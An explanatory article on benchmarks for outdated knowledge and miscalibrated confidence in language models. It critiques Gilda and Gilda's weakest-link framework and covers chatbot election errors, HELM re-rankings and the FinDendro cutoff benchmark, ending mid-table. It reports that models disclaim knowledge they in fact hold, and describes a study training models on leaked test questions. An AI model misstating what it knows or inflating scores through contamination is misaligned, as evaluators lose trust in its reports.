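# Benchmarks that test whether language models know when their knowledge is stale or their confidence is inflated

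## Outdated knowledge, misplaced confidence and why accuracy scores miss both

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers questions using patterns learned from a vast body of text. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an answer key, and they usually report accuracy, the share of answers that match the key. Accuracy does not show whether an answer has gone out of date since the developer collected the text, or whether the model expresses more confidence than its record justifies. A small group of benchmarks, most of them from 2025 and 2026, tries to measure whether models notice either problem.

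### How training fixes knowledge at a date

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training text well. The parameters stay fixed once the developer releases the model, so its knowledge of who runs a country or when a tax return falls due dates from when the training text was written. Developers can train the model further on newer text, but this is expensive and can damage what the model learnt before. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives this risk of damage as one reason why major updates are rare.

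Developers publish a stated cutoff, the date at which they say a model's training data end. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reference page for developers, lists April 30, 2026 for that model. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four models in the company's November 2026 range. A new model's knowledge is already out of date on the day it is released. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came out on September 1, 2026 with a cutoff in June.

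A model's knowledge also tapers off more gradually than a single cutoff date suggests. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025, the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the same model's training text. The last months are presumably thin because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Researchers can also estimate a cutoff from a model's answers to dated questions (the measured cutoff), or from how far forward the model behaves as if it knew the facts (the claimed cutoff), and neither necessarily matches the stated one.

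*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured how much worse language models predict new text as their training data ages. The researchers trained pairs of models on equal amounts of news or scientific abstracts and tested them on text from 2018 and 2019. One model's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's also included text from the two test years. The model with the older data had a perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, that was 6% to 16% higher, and the gap widened as the test text got further from the end of its training period. A larger model deteriorated in the same way. Predictions of names and numbers worsened most, as one would expect with words like "Ardern", the surname of a New Zealand prime minister who took office just after the training text ended.

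The same experiment hints at the usual remedy, retrieval. The model's perplexity on a newly prominent word was about 695 at the word's first appearance in a news article, but 76 at its second, when the model could still read the first. A model can copy from text it is given even if its parameters hold nothing on the subject. Retrieval uses this ability by fetching documents, typically through a web search, and giving them to the model along with the question.

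In many products, the model decides whether to search, using the same dated knowledge that the search is supposed to correct. The need to search is obvious when a user asks for this morning's exchange rate, but not when a user asks for a senator to write to, although the senator it recommends may have left office. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests agents, meaning models that can run searches and take several steps on their own, on requests like the one for a senator, where the right response depends on a change that the user never mentions. An agent recommending a senator may look up the current members of the Senate Judiciary Committee. A senator who has left would be missing from that list, so the search could reveal the change, but only if the agent checks whether that senator is on it.

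Some evidence suggests that models distinguish what they know from what they cannot know. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) gave five commercial models questions about news from November 17 and 18, 2025, which was after their cutoffs as far as the researchers knew, and questions that fell within their knowledge. Without a search tool, the models abstained, by declining to answer or saying that they did not know, on 43% to 77% of the news questions and at most 0.5% of the others. Even the most cautious model therefore attempted about a quarter of the questions it had no means of answering, and the least cautious attempted more than half. The study attributes part of the difference in abstention to how the questions were worded. This limits what the result shows about stale knowledge, because a question often reads the same after its answer has changed.

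### Stale answers and fabricated answers

Suppose a developer trains a model on text that ends in mid-2024, and a user asks it in the summer of 2025 who the president of the United States is. "Joe Biden" is a stale answer because it was correct when the model was trained but no longer is. "Hillary Clinton" is a fabricated answer because it was never correct. A grader who has only the current answer, Donald Trump, marks both wrong without distinguishing between them.

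The difference matters because the two errors have different causes and need different fixes. The stale answer comes from real knowledge with no indication of when it stops being true. The model could have avoided this error by identifying the question as changeable, meaning that its correct answer depends on when someone asks it. Accounting for the date would not have prevented the fabricated answer.

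Models have had trouble in practice with who the current president is. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the system prompt of Claude 4.6, the standing instructions that Anthropic places ahead of every conversation, stated that Trump was the current president and gave his inauguration date. Willison attributes the need for this reminder partly to the model's cutoff. Yet Anthropic dates the training data of both 4.6 models to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. A fact can evidently fall inside the stated cutoff and still need reinforcement, perhaps because so much older text contradicts it.

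Facts added to a prompt to update a model also go out of date. In a later notice to its models about US export controls that were lifted on June 30, 2026, Anthropic added that things may have changed since and that the model should check for newer information when it can search. Few of the documents a model reads include such a warning.

Outdated facts are harder to spot when they are buried in advice. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and gave no indication that they might be out of date. It also did not mention that the European Union had made 15 µg/dL its limit in February 2024. The example is imperfect because a European limit does not bind an American employer, but it shows how an old number can affect a recommendation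 even when nobody asked for the number.

### Calibration and the ageing model

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model attaches 90% confidence to a batch of answers and nine in ten of them are correct, it is well calibrated on that batch. The Brier score turns this into a number. For each answer, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong) and square the result; the score is the average over all *N* answers:

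$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who states 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

If a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence in each answer and gets 90 right, its confidence matches its overall accuracy exactly. Each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so its Brier score is (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.09.

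A year later, someone asks the same model the same 100 questions. The correct answers to 18 of the 90 questions it originally got right have changed, so it now gets 72 right, assuming none of its wrong answers has become correct. The model hasn't changed, so it still gives 90% confidence for each answer, and its Brier score is (72 × 0.01 + 28 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.234. That is barely better than the 0.25 it would get by giving 50% confidence every time. Outdated knowledge alone has made a well-calibrated model overconfident by 18 percentage points.

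Could the model have known? It could not have known that a particular minister had resigned. But given today's date it could have worked out that a year or more had passed since its training, and it could have known that ministers resign and that the boiling point of water stays put. Suppose that 30 of the 100 questions are changeable, that the model originally got 27 of those right, and that all 18 changes fell among them. It is now right on 9 of the 30 changeable questions and on 63 of the 70 fixed ones. Here are three ways it might state its confidence, with the answers themselves identical in each case:

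| Stated confidence a year after training | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 72% | 0.234 |
| 72% on every question | 72% | 0.202 |
| 90% on fixed questions, 30% on changeable ones | 72% | 0.126 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. It counts the 28 wrong answers but does not measure whether the model gave any warning about which answers might be wrong. It can even penalise good judgement. If the model declined to answer the 30 changeable questions, it would avoid 21 wrong answers but lose 9 right ones, and its accuracy over the full set would fall from 72% to 63%.

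The Brier score cannot be used to distinguish outdated knowledge from plain overconfidence. A brand-new model that is right on 72% of questions and states 90% confidence throughout also scores 0.234. To separate the two problems, a grader needs the former answers as well as the current ones. In the example, this comparison divides the 28 errors into 18 stale answers and 10 that were wrong from the start. The answer key must also be up to date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that widely used factuality benchmarks still contain outdated answers, and grading with such a key marks stale answers as correct.

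### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

Voting rules make a good natural test because they change between elections, differ by state and have official answers. Ahead of the US midterms of November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned a large test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. For 5.9%, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

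The 13.9% combines outdated answers with answers that were wrong in some other way. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a smaller study from June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counted the two separately. The researchers asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. Human analysts coded an answer as outdated if it presented a previous election's logistics or a recently changed law as current, and as inaccurate if it was wrong for any other reason. In English, 6% of answers were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the outlier, with 20% of its answers outdated.

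All six models had web search switched on, so being able to look up current information did not remove the problem. The rates probably overstate what a typical voter would encounter, because the researchers chose the states partly for their recent rule changes. They ran each question only once per model and language, so the ranking of models is rough. They also reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer products. Some errors are also hard to classify. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark put Election Day on November 4, 2026, instead of November 3. No election was ever due on that date, so strictly the answer is fabricated, but November 4 was Election Day in 2025, and the model more likely attached the new year to the old date.

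OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that ChatGPT would display voting and registration details from a partner, Democracy Works, when Americans asked about them, instead of relying on the model's own knowledge. This is sensible for a subject that everyone knows can change. It offers little help with the senator or the blood lead limit, where somebody first has to notice that the answer may have changed.

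### From dated questions to three abilities

Time-sensitive question sets date back to the start of the decade. TimeQA (2021) used questions whose answers depend on the period named in the question, and StreamingQA (2022) paired questions drawn from years of news with the dates on which they were supposedly asked. The *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (2023) describes FreshQA (2023) as a test of up-to-date world knowledge. FreshQA's makers revise its answer key as the world changes.

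These sets mostly reward the right answer for the right date. A model in daily use also needs three other abilities. Awareness of time means recognising that its own knowledge stops at some date, that time has passed since, and that the answer to a given question may have changed. Detection of stale evidence means noticing when a retrieved document, a tool result or a saved memory no longer describes the world as it is. Resistance to trust inflation means not letting confidence in a conclusion rise above what the support warrants, for instance after reading three web pages that all copy the same old notice. In *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*, a paper about software teams that work with AI assistants, Gilda and Gilda (2026) set the limit on confidence at the reliability of the weakest piece of support, and they want every piece of evidence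 to carry an expiry date.

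## The call for benchmarks of expiring evidence and inflated confidence

In their January position paper, Gilda and Gilda argue that teams should record how good the evidence behind a technical decision was and when somebody must check it again. In one of their examples, a developer asks a coding assistant whether to store login sessions in Redis or Memcached, two programs that keep data in memory for fast access. The developer builds on the answer, and nobody returns to it when traffic triples or a library changes. Gilda and Gilda turn to the models themselves only near the end, where they call for benchmarks of temporal awareness, detection of stale evidence and resistance to trust inflation.

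Two more papers followed. In April, *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) developed the mathematics. In July, *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) applied the same ideas to benchmark scores. Anyone designing the benchmarks would naturally start from the definitions in these papers, some of which would penalise a model that reasons well.

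### Ceilings and expiry dates

The framework in the January paper gives every claim a reliability between 0 and 1. The form of the evidence sets a ceiling on that number:

| Level | Kind of evidence | Example | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | Informal impression | A system "felt faster" in a trial run | 70% |
| F1 | Structured argument | A written comparison of trade-offs | 85% |
| F2 | Measurement | A load test at 12,000 requests per second | 95% |
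| F3 | Formal proof | A machine-checked proof about the design | 100% |

The ceilings hold however much evidence there is, so reports from ten colleagues who all felt that a system ran faster cannot raise the claim above 70%. A second set of ceilings depends on which checks the claim has passed: 35% for an untested conjecture, 75% once somebody has checked its logic and 100% once it has passed an empirical test. The lower of the two ceilings applies. Evidence from elsewhere loses points, from 0.1 for a similar setting to 0.9 for an unrelated one. For example, an outside benchmark with a reliability of 0.8 loses 0.4, leaving 0.4.

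One example shows why the ceilings are useful. A coding assistant recommended a library called FastJSON, and three mentions on the forum Stack Overflow supported the choice. The framework treats both the recommendation and the mentions as untested conjecture, so the team had to run a benchmark, which showed that FastJSON was 40% slower. The team went back to the standard library.

The percentages are guesses. In the April paper the authors call them configurable defaults and say they have not calibrated them against outcomes, but in the July paper they write that the ceilings are not arbitrary. They justify the 70% ceiling for ratings by a language model partly by citing an Anthropic finding that models' written reasoning was faithful to their actual computation only 25% to 39% of the time. In April they had used the same finding to derive a 39% ceiling for evidence that a model generates.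 It is hard to see how either number follows, since a model can reach a right answer and still misdescribe how it got there.

The expiry date on each piece of evidence marks the end of its validity window. If *R*(*e*) is the reliability of evidence *e*, its reliability at time *t* is

$$R(e,t)=\begin{cases}R(e) & \text{if } t \le \text{expiry date of } e\\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the date passes, the software alerts the team, which must re-check the evidence, waive the check with a written reason or retire the decision. The rule also applies to negative evidence, so a claim that a test had lowered to 0.05 rises to 0.1 when the test expires. Gilda and Gilda explain that 0.1 represents no longer knowing, not a small improvement.

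That makes 0.1 a reasonable warning flag for a team, but a poor target for a model's stated confidence. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 expired documents are still correct. If the model follows the rule and gives each one a 10% chance of being right, its Brier score is 0.65. If it says 80% each time, its score is 0.16. The rule also drops from full trust to almost none on the expiry date, although most facts do not become doubtful on a particular day. A fact with a 95% chance of being right today, and a 10% chance of changing each year, still has about an 86% chance of being right a year from now.

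The July paper suggests that the length of the window should depend on how rigorous the evidence is, with weeks for ratings by crowd workers, months for a controlled study and no limit for a formal proof. Rigour seems like the wrong criterion, because how quickly evidence goes stale depends mostly on how changeable its subject is. A careful load test becomes useless the day after a major upgrade, while a casual remark that a building has four floors could stay true for a century. A model would have to judge for itself how changeable a subject is.

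### The audit of 62 decisions

To show that stale evidence is a real problem, Gilda and Gilda reviewed 62 architectural decisions in two of their own projects, using records from December 2025 and January 2026. One was a web application by a single developer, with 32 decisions and a 60-day window for evidence. The other was a set of small connected services by two developers, with 30 decisions and a 45-day window. Seven decisions in each project had outlived their evidence, 14 in all (23%). The developers had discovered 12 of these only when the decisions caused trouble, during incidents or while restructuring code, and the audit found the other two. Understanding a stale decision took 4.2 hours on average.

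The 23% figure is a poor measure of how quickly evidence goes bad, because the authors chose the windows. If all evidence expires within 60 days and nobody renews it, every decision will be stale after 60 days, so the stale share at any moment depends on how many decisions are old enough. The authors acknowledge that shorter windows automatically produce more staleness, and that they don't know when any decision actually became invalid.

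Expired evidence may still be correct. The paper's appendix describes three cases of expired or outdated evidence, and none of them shows the evidence to be wrong. In one, a team re-ran a comparison of AI models after it had expired, and the new result confirmed its choice. In another, a team checked a newer version of a payment company's documentation and found that the behaviour it relied on was still supported. In the third, the team postponed the check until after a planned upgrade.

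The 12 decisions that caused trouble are better evidence, but the audit does not report how many of the 48 decisions with unexpired evidence also caused trouble. Without that number, nobody can tell whether an expiry date predicts problems or whether a fair share of all decisions eventually cause them. The paper also says that its system would have flagged all 14 in advance. This is true by definition, because a decision counts as stale once its date has passed, which is also when the system sends an alert. It does not show that the alert would have come before the incident or that anyone would have acted on it. The paper acknowledges that the claim is counterfactual and that studying one's own projects invites confirmation bias.

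### The weakest-link rule

A decision usually rests on several pieces of evidence. Under the weakest-link rule, the lowest score among them becomes the score of the whole decision. The main example in the January paper is a decision to use Redis, which depends on three premises:

- a benchmark showing that Redis is fast enough (0.95)
- a forecast of peak traffic, extrapolated from a blog post (0.70)
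- the vendor's documentation on how far the system can grow (0.90)

The mean of the three scores is 0.85, the product is 0.60 and the minimum is 0.70. The paper's objection to the mean is persuasive. If the traffic forecast is wrong, the design fails however good the benchmark was, and an average of 0.85 hides this. The minimum also identifies what to fix. The paper rejects the product because it "penalizes more evidence".

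When every premise in a chain must hold, though, adding premises ought to lower confidence. If each score is the probability that its premise is true, the chance that all three are true cannot exceed 0.70, and it reaches 0.70 only if the other two premises never fail when the traffic forecast holds. If the failures are independent, the chance is 0.60. If no two failures coincide, it is 0.55. The minimum is therefore the most optimistic figure that the three scores allow, even though the paper presents it as the conservative choice. The gap widens as premises are added. Ten independent premises at 0.9 are all true only 35% of the time, so a model that stated 90% confidence in all ten together would pass a weakest-link test while being overconfident by 55 percentage points.

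The weakest-link rule can also underestimate an agent's chance of success. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that can retry a failed step or change its plan may still succeed after one failure. If a search works half the time and the agent can make three independent attempts, it will succeed 87.5% of the time, compared with the 50% the rule would give.

Taking the minimum is an established rule in possibilistic logic, a system for reasoning with graded certainty, where a conclusion is as certain as the least certain formula used to derive it. But a calibration test needs predictions of how often something turns out to be true, and the degrees in possibilistic logic only express how firmly one formula is held compared with another.

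The Redis example is also inconsistent with the framework's ceilings. Gilda and Gilda classify the vendor's documentation as F1 evidence, which has a ceiling of 0.85, but score it at 0.90. This makes no difference while the traffic forecast is the weakest premise. But they also say that replacing the forecast with a proper load test would raise the decision's score to 0.90, when the ceiling would limit it to 0.85. If someone also judged that the documentation described a different setting, the penalty of 0.4 would lower the score to about 0.50. The final number depends heavily on classifications that two reasonable people could easily disagree about.

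Another of their examples misapplies the rule. A decision has supporting evidence scored at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, and the 0.30 is a blog post that contradicts published benchmarks. The minimum is 0.30, which the authors consider the correct warning. But the decision doesn't rest on the blog post. An unreliable source that disagrees with two reliable ones should reduce confidence slightly, but under this rule, the less reliable the source is, the more it lowers the score. A team could restore its score to 0.90 by deleting the post from its records.

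The experimental support the authors cite for the rule is thinner than they suggest. In April and July they credit Jacovi and colleagues with showing that a chain of reasoning is only as reliable as its weakest step. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset for testing programs that check a model's reasoning. People labelled 3,360 steps from 1,002 model answers, and the researchers counted a chain as correct if every relevant step was correct. Since this is how they defined a correct chain, it isn't evidence that weak steps predict wrong answers. Jacovi and colleagues also note that a final answer can be right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

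In January the authors cited a different paper for a similar claim, that an agent's least confident step predicts failure better than any overall average. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a model to estimate an agent's chance of success from features of its entire run, including both the broad course of its confidence and small fluctuations. The least confident step may well be informative, but a method that learns from the whole run is very different from a rule that uses only the minimum.

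### The formal argument

The April paper tries to put the rule on a firmer footing. It lists five conditions that any method of combining scores should meet:

- A single score stays as it is (the authors call this idempotence).
- The order of the evidence makes no difference.
- Changing a piece of evidence affects only the conclusions that depend on it.
- The result never exceeds the lowest score.
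- Raising one score never lowers the result.

The minimum meets all five conditions. According to the paper, the mean fails both the first condition and the ban on exceeding the lowest score. But the mean of a single score is that score, so it meets the first condition. It also meets a stronger version, in which combining a score with itself changes nothing. In the paper's own example, three premises at 0.4 average to 0.4. The paper objects that this makes three weak premises look as good as one controlled experiment at 0.4, but the minimum of three 0.4s is also 0.4, so the objection applies equally to the paper's own rule.

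The mean violates only the ban on exceeding the lowest score, which is the point in dispute. The product satisfies all five conditions as stated, so they don't single out the minimum.

They also rely on a theorem about t-norms, a family of functions from fuzzy logic that combine two numbers between 0 and 1. A t-norm *T* ignores the order and grouping of its inputs, never falls when an input rises, and leaves a number unchanged when it combines that number with 1. The theorem states that the minimum is the only t-norm for which *T*(*x*, *x*) = *x*. The proof takes one line. For any *x* no greater than *y*,

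$$x = T(x,x) \le T(x,y) \le T(x,1) = x,$$

so *T*(*x*, *y*) must equal *x*, the smaller of the two. The proof is correct, but it cannot settle the argument. Because a t-norm leaves a number unchanged when combined with 1, it can never give a result above its lowest input. The mean is not a t-norm at all, since the mean of 0.4 and 1 is 0.7. The theorem therefore picks the minimum from a family of rules that already obey the weakest-link bound, and gives no reason to accept the bound in the first place.

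The authors also tested their software with 100 properties and 16 further stress tests, on more than 100,000 random cases. These tests are good for finding programming errors, and they show that the program follows its designers' rules. They don't measure whether the resulting numbers match how often decisions turn out well.

### Independent reports and copied ones

The weakest-link rule has a more basic problem with evidence that agrees. In Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in, independent reports of the same fact should raise confidence above what any one of them supports. Suppose the odds that a museum has changed its opening hours are 1 to 1, and a report of a change is twice as likely if the change is real. One report doubles the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Two more such reports from people who checked independently each double the odds again, bringing them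 to 8 to 1, or 89%. If those two reports merely copied the first, the probability should stay at 67%.

The following table compares this with the methods of combining scores that appear in the Gildas' papers, giving each report a score of 67%.

| Method | Three independent reports | Three copies of one report |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | 89% | 67% |
| Minimum | 67% | 67% |
| Mean | 67% | 67% |
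| Product | 30% | 30% |
| Probabilistic sum | 96% | 96% |

The probabilistic sum is the chance that at least one report is right if each is right independently. Bayesian updating is the only method here that accounts for where the reports came from, so it alone gives different answers for copied and independent reports. The minimum gives the right answer for copies but ignores the support that independent reports add. A benchmark that defined trust inflation as confidence above the weakest support would penalise a model for giving the correct 89%. It also would not measure whether the model's confidence rises for independent reports but not for copies, which matters most in a test of repeated evidence.

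Gilda and Gilda raise the Bayesian objection and accept it. They reply that the right method depends on how the evidence fits together. The minimum applies in a serial structure, where each step depends on the one before, but is too cautious in a parallel structure, where separate pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. They use the minimum everywhere for now because they "prefer false conservatism to false confidence", and propose that later software detect the structure and choose a suitable method.

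The distinction is sound, but the January paper's remedy for independent evidence lowers confidence when it should raise it. The paper recommends multiplying the scores, which in the museum example turns three reports in favour of a change into a 30% chance, down from 50% before any report came in. It also calls for learned methods that beat the minimum on non-serial evidence while meeting all five conditions. One of those conditions forbids any result above the lowest score, so no such method could reach 89%. The only solution is to relax that condition for non-serial evidence, which the paper elsewhere accepts may be necessary.

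The April paper takes that way out without acknowledging it. It proposes to group evidence by role and combine quality reviews by probabilistic sum, so that two reviews at 0.8 yield 0.96. The paper states that this preserves the weakest-link bound because every method used within a group is a t-norm. The probabilistic sum is not a t-norm, since 0.96 is higher than either review's 0.8. It is sensible to let agreement between reviewers raise the score, but doing so abandons the bound, and the combined score is too high if one reviewer has copied from the other.

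### Trust inflation in benchmark scores

The July paper turns from software decisions to the evaluation of language models and describes three ways a published score can create more confidence than it deserves. The first is averaging, which lets strong results on common tasks hide a weak one that matters. A model with 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factual accuracy, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence has a mean of 0.79. The second is self-assessment, because a grader from the same model family shares the training data and blind spots of the model that wrote the answers. Finally, scores go stale because leaderboards keep displaying results after the test questions have leaked into training data or the model has changed.

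Here the authors no longer insist on the minimum. They propose a family of averages with adjustable pessimism, based on the ordered weighted average. An evaluator sorts the *n* scores from highest to lowest, written *s*₍₁₎ to *s*₍ₙ₎, gives each position a weight *w*, with weights that add up to 1, and sums the weighted scores:

$$\text{OWA}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, s_{(i)}, \qquad \rho = 1-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(n-i)\,w_i$$

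*ρ* measures how pessimistic the weighting is. It is 1 when all the weight is on the lowest score, which gives the minimum, 0 when all the weight is on the highest, which gives the maximum, and 0.5 when the weights are equal, which gives the ordinary mean. In the example above, weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from the highest score to the lowest give *ρ* = 0.67 and a combined score of 0.71, between the minimum of 0.41 and the mean of 0.79. The paper recommends that evaluators state which *ρ* they used. This is good advice, but evaluators would need to publish the weights, because different weights can have the same *ρ* and give different scores. Putting half the weight on the highest score and half on the lowest also gives *ρ* = 0.5, but in the example the combined score is 0.68 instead of 0.79.

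The paper re-ranks the models on two versions of HELM, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, to show how much it matters whether models are ranked by their mean score or their minimum score across sets of tasks. HELM Capabilities had 22 models and five sets of tasks. Ranking by minimum moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to twelfth, because it scored only 0.28 on a set of hard mathematics problems, but the other four models in the top five stayed there. On HELM Lite, which had 54 models and ten sets of tasks, the two top fives had no model in common, and one model moved 21 places. The two complete rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical order.

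The paper concludes that ranking by minimum rewards models that don't collapse where evaluation is hardest. A simpler explanation is that one of the ten tasks is scored on a scale that gives much lower numbers. HELM Lite scores most tasks by the share of answers that match the key, but it scores translation with BLEU. BLEU counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference version, so a good translation in different words can get a low score. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, 2025) lists the best HELM Lite result on each task as of May 1, 2025. The best score was 26.2% on translation, 50.2% on factual questions without a source text, and above 75% on each of the other eight tasks.

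If no model scores above 0.262 on translation, no model's minimum can be higher than that. A strong model's minimum will nearly always be its translation (BLEU) score, so ranking by minimum mostly ranks the top models by translation. Gilda and Gilda report that the weakest link is consistently a hard subtask, and for HELM Lite they give the translation score of 0.26. They also name Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems, as a weakest link on both leaderboards, but it is not among HELM Lite's ten tasks.

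Differences in scale between tasks can change which model ranks higher, as an invented example shows. Model A scores 0.80 on a medical exam and 0.20 on translation, while model B scores 0.60 and 0.22. If models are ranked by their lowest raw score, B beats A by 0.22 to 0.20, despite being far worse at medicine and barely better at translation. Dividing each score by the best that Hasan and colleagues recorded for the task (0.863 for medicine and 0.262 for translation) gives A 0.93 and 0.76, and B 0.70 and 0.84. A now beats B by 0.76 to 0.70, and B's weakest ability is medicine. This correction is crude, but scores need some correction before the minimum can identify a model's weakest ability.

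Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) recognised the problem of mixed scales in *HELM Lite*. They called averaging different metrics "dubious semantically" and instead ranked models by mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the tasks. They also advised readers to take the BLEU result with a grain of salt. The plain mean that Gilda and Gilda criticise was therefore not HELM Lite's ranking method at launch.

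HELM's tasks also fail the July paper's own test for when to use the minimum. The paper calls two abilities serial if failure at one undermines the meaning of the other, as when a coherent answer is false. It calls them parallel if they can fail independently, as with performance in English and in Spanish. HELM's tasks seem to be parallel, since poor translation from Czech does not make a correct answer to a medical question any less correct.

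The minimum does catch one kind of problem that the mean misses. Hasan and colleagues trained small, old models directly on HELM Lite's public test questions. One model, with 139 million parameters, learnt nine of the ten tasks this way and scored 0% on the tenth, which it had not seen. Its mean over all ten was still 78.6%, higher than the 76.7% average of the best leaderboard scores on each task. The minimum reveals the cheating here, but only because the researchers held one task back. The model's lowest score on the tasks it had trained on was 66%, so a model trained on all ten could have looked excellent by either measure.

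The July paper proposes giving benchmark scores an expiry date, and leaked test questions are one reason to do so. It leaves trying this on the leaderboards to later work. HELM would have been a fitting case because its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, states that the project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, the month before the paper's date.

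### What the call leaves open

None of the three papers contains a benchmark of the abilities that the authors want tested. The papers include no test items, scoring method or model results for temporal awareness, stale evidence or trust inflation. The April paper mentions preliminary trials in which GPT-4o made fewer execution errors on machine-learning tasks when it used the framework, but it gives no figures. Fewer errors in running code also would not show that a model recognises old evidence.

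The framework also solves an easier problem than the one in the call. In the framework, someone attaches an expiry date to a piece of evidence, and software compares that date with today's. A model that reads a web page or recalls something from its training usually has no such date, so it must infer from the subject, the wording and the time that has passed whether the information may have changed. The papers do not specify whether a model that finds that information may be stale should lower its confidence, search again or decline to answer, or how many points each response should earn.

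## Whether a model knows where its knowledge ends (FinDendro and LLMLagBench)

To recognize that its knowledge may be out of date, a model needs some idea of where that knowledge ends. The most direct test of this is FinDendro, a finance benchmark introduced in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Analysts test forecasting models on the past, for instance by giving a model the data available in May 2023 and asking for June's inflation rate. Such a backtest is worthless if the model's training data included the June figure. To avoid this, analysts rely on the developer's stated cutoff, ask the model what it knows, or tell it to answer as of a past date. FinDendro checks all three safeguards.

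### One fact, four prompts

FinDendro contains 2,226 dated US facts from January 1999 to September 2026. They are 1,353 monthly economic figures such as inflation and mortgage rates, 540 month-end share prices, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's target interest rate (raised, lowered or unchanged). The answer key uses the values published at the time, not later revisions.

Every fact yields four multiple-choice prompts, grouped into three tasks. For the inflation rate of June 2023, the candidate values are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%:

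- Task 1 asks what inflation was in June 2023, and the model picks one of the four values.
- The "recall" version of Task 2 asks the model to recall the figure. Each value appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess by a model that does not know, which makes eight options.
- The "predict" version of Task 2 asks the model to predict the figure. Each value again appears twice, with a claim either to know the outcome already or not to know it.
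- Task 3 repeats the "predict" version, but first tells the model to assume that today is May 31, 2023 and to answer as it would on that date.

The test requires every model to choose a value, so it can detect when a model claims not to know the answer but still picks the right one.

A model could also get many answers right without remembering them, by picking the option closest to the previous month's figure. Qian and colleagues therefore drop the 47% of numerical facts for which that option is correct. The June 2023 inflation item stays in because the option closest to May's 4.0% is 3.4%, while the correct answer is 3.0%.

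The Federal Reserve decisions need a different control, because "unchanged" is correct in 78% of months. For these, the researchers use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the separate accuracies for increases, cuts and unchanged months. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores 33%. After both controls, 1,340 facts remain, and blind guessing would score about 27% on them.

The measured cutoff comes from Task 1. If *B* is the model's accuracy on controlled facts from 2015 to 2020 and *C* is the chance rate of 0.27, the threshold is

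$$T = C + \tfrac{1}{2}(B - C)$$

The measured cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above *T*. For a model that scored 67% on the older facts, *T* would be 47%. The claimed cutoff, which comes from the "recall" prompts, is the last quarter in which the share of facts the model claims to know stays above half its 2015–2020 level.

### What the models claim and what they get right

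The researchers tested some small models and four large ones. All four large models had newer successors by the time the paper appeared in October 2026. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the controlled facts but claimed to know only 38% of facts. It was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it did not know. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, but its guess of $55.51 was correct to the cent.

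Qian and colleagues conclude that most of the large models know more than they claim to. The calculation exaggerates this, partly because the 38% refers to all 2,226 facts, while the 76% refers only to the 1,340 controlled ones. GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts, calculated from the paper's figures for how many it disclaimed before and after its measured cutoff.

The other is that accuracy includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model either remembers a fact or guesses blindly. If it remembers a share *k*, then GPT-5's 0.76 must equal *k* + 0.27(1 − *k*), so *k* is 0.67. The same two corrections for all four models give:

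| Model | Claims to know, all facts | Claims to know, controlled facts | Right, controlled facts | Remembered, controlled facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 45% | 76% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28% | 36% | 54% | 37% |
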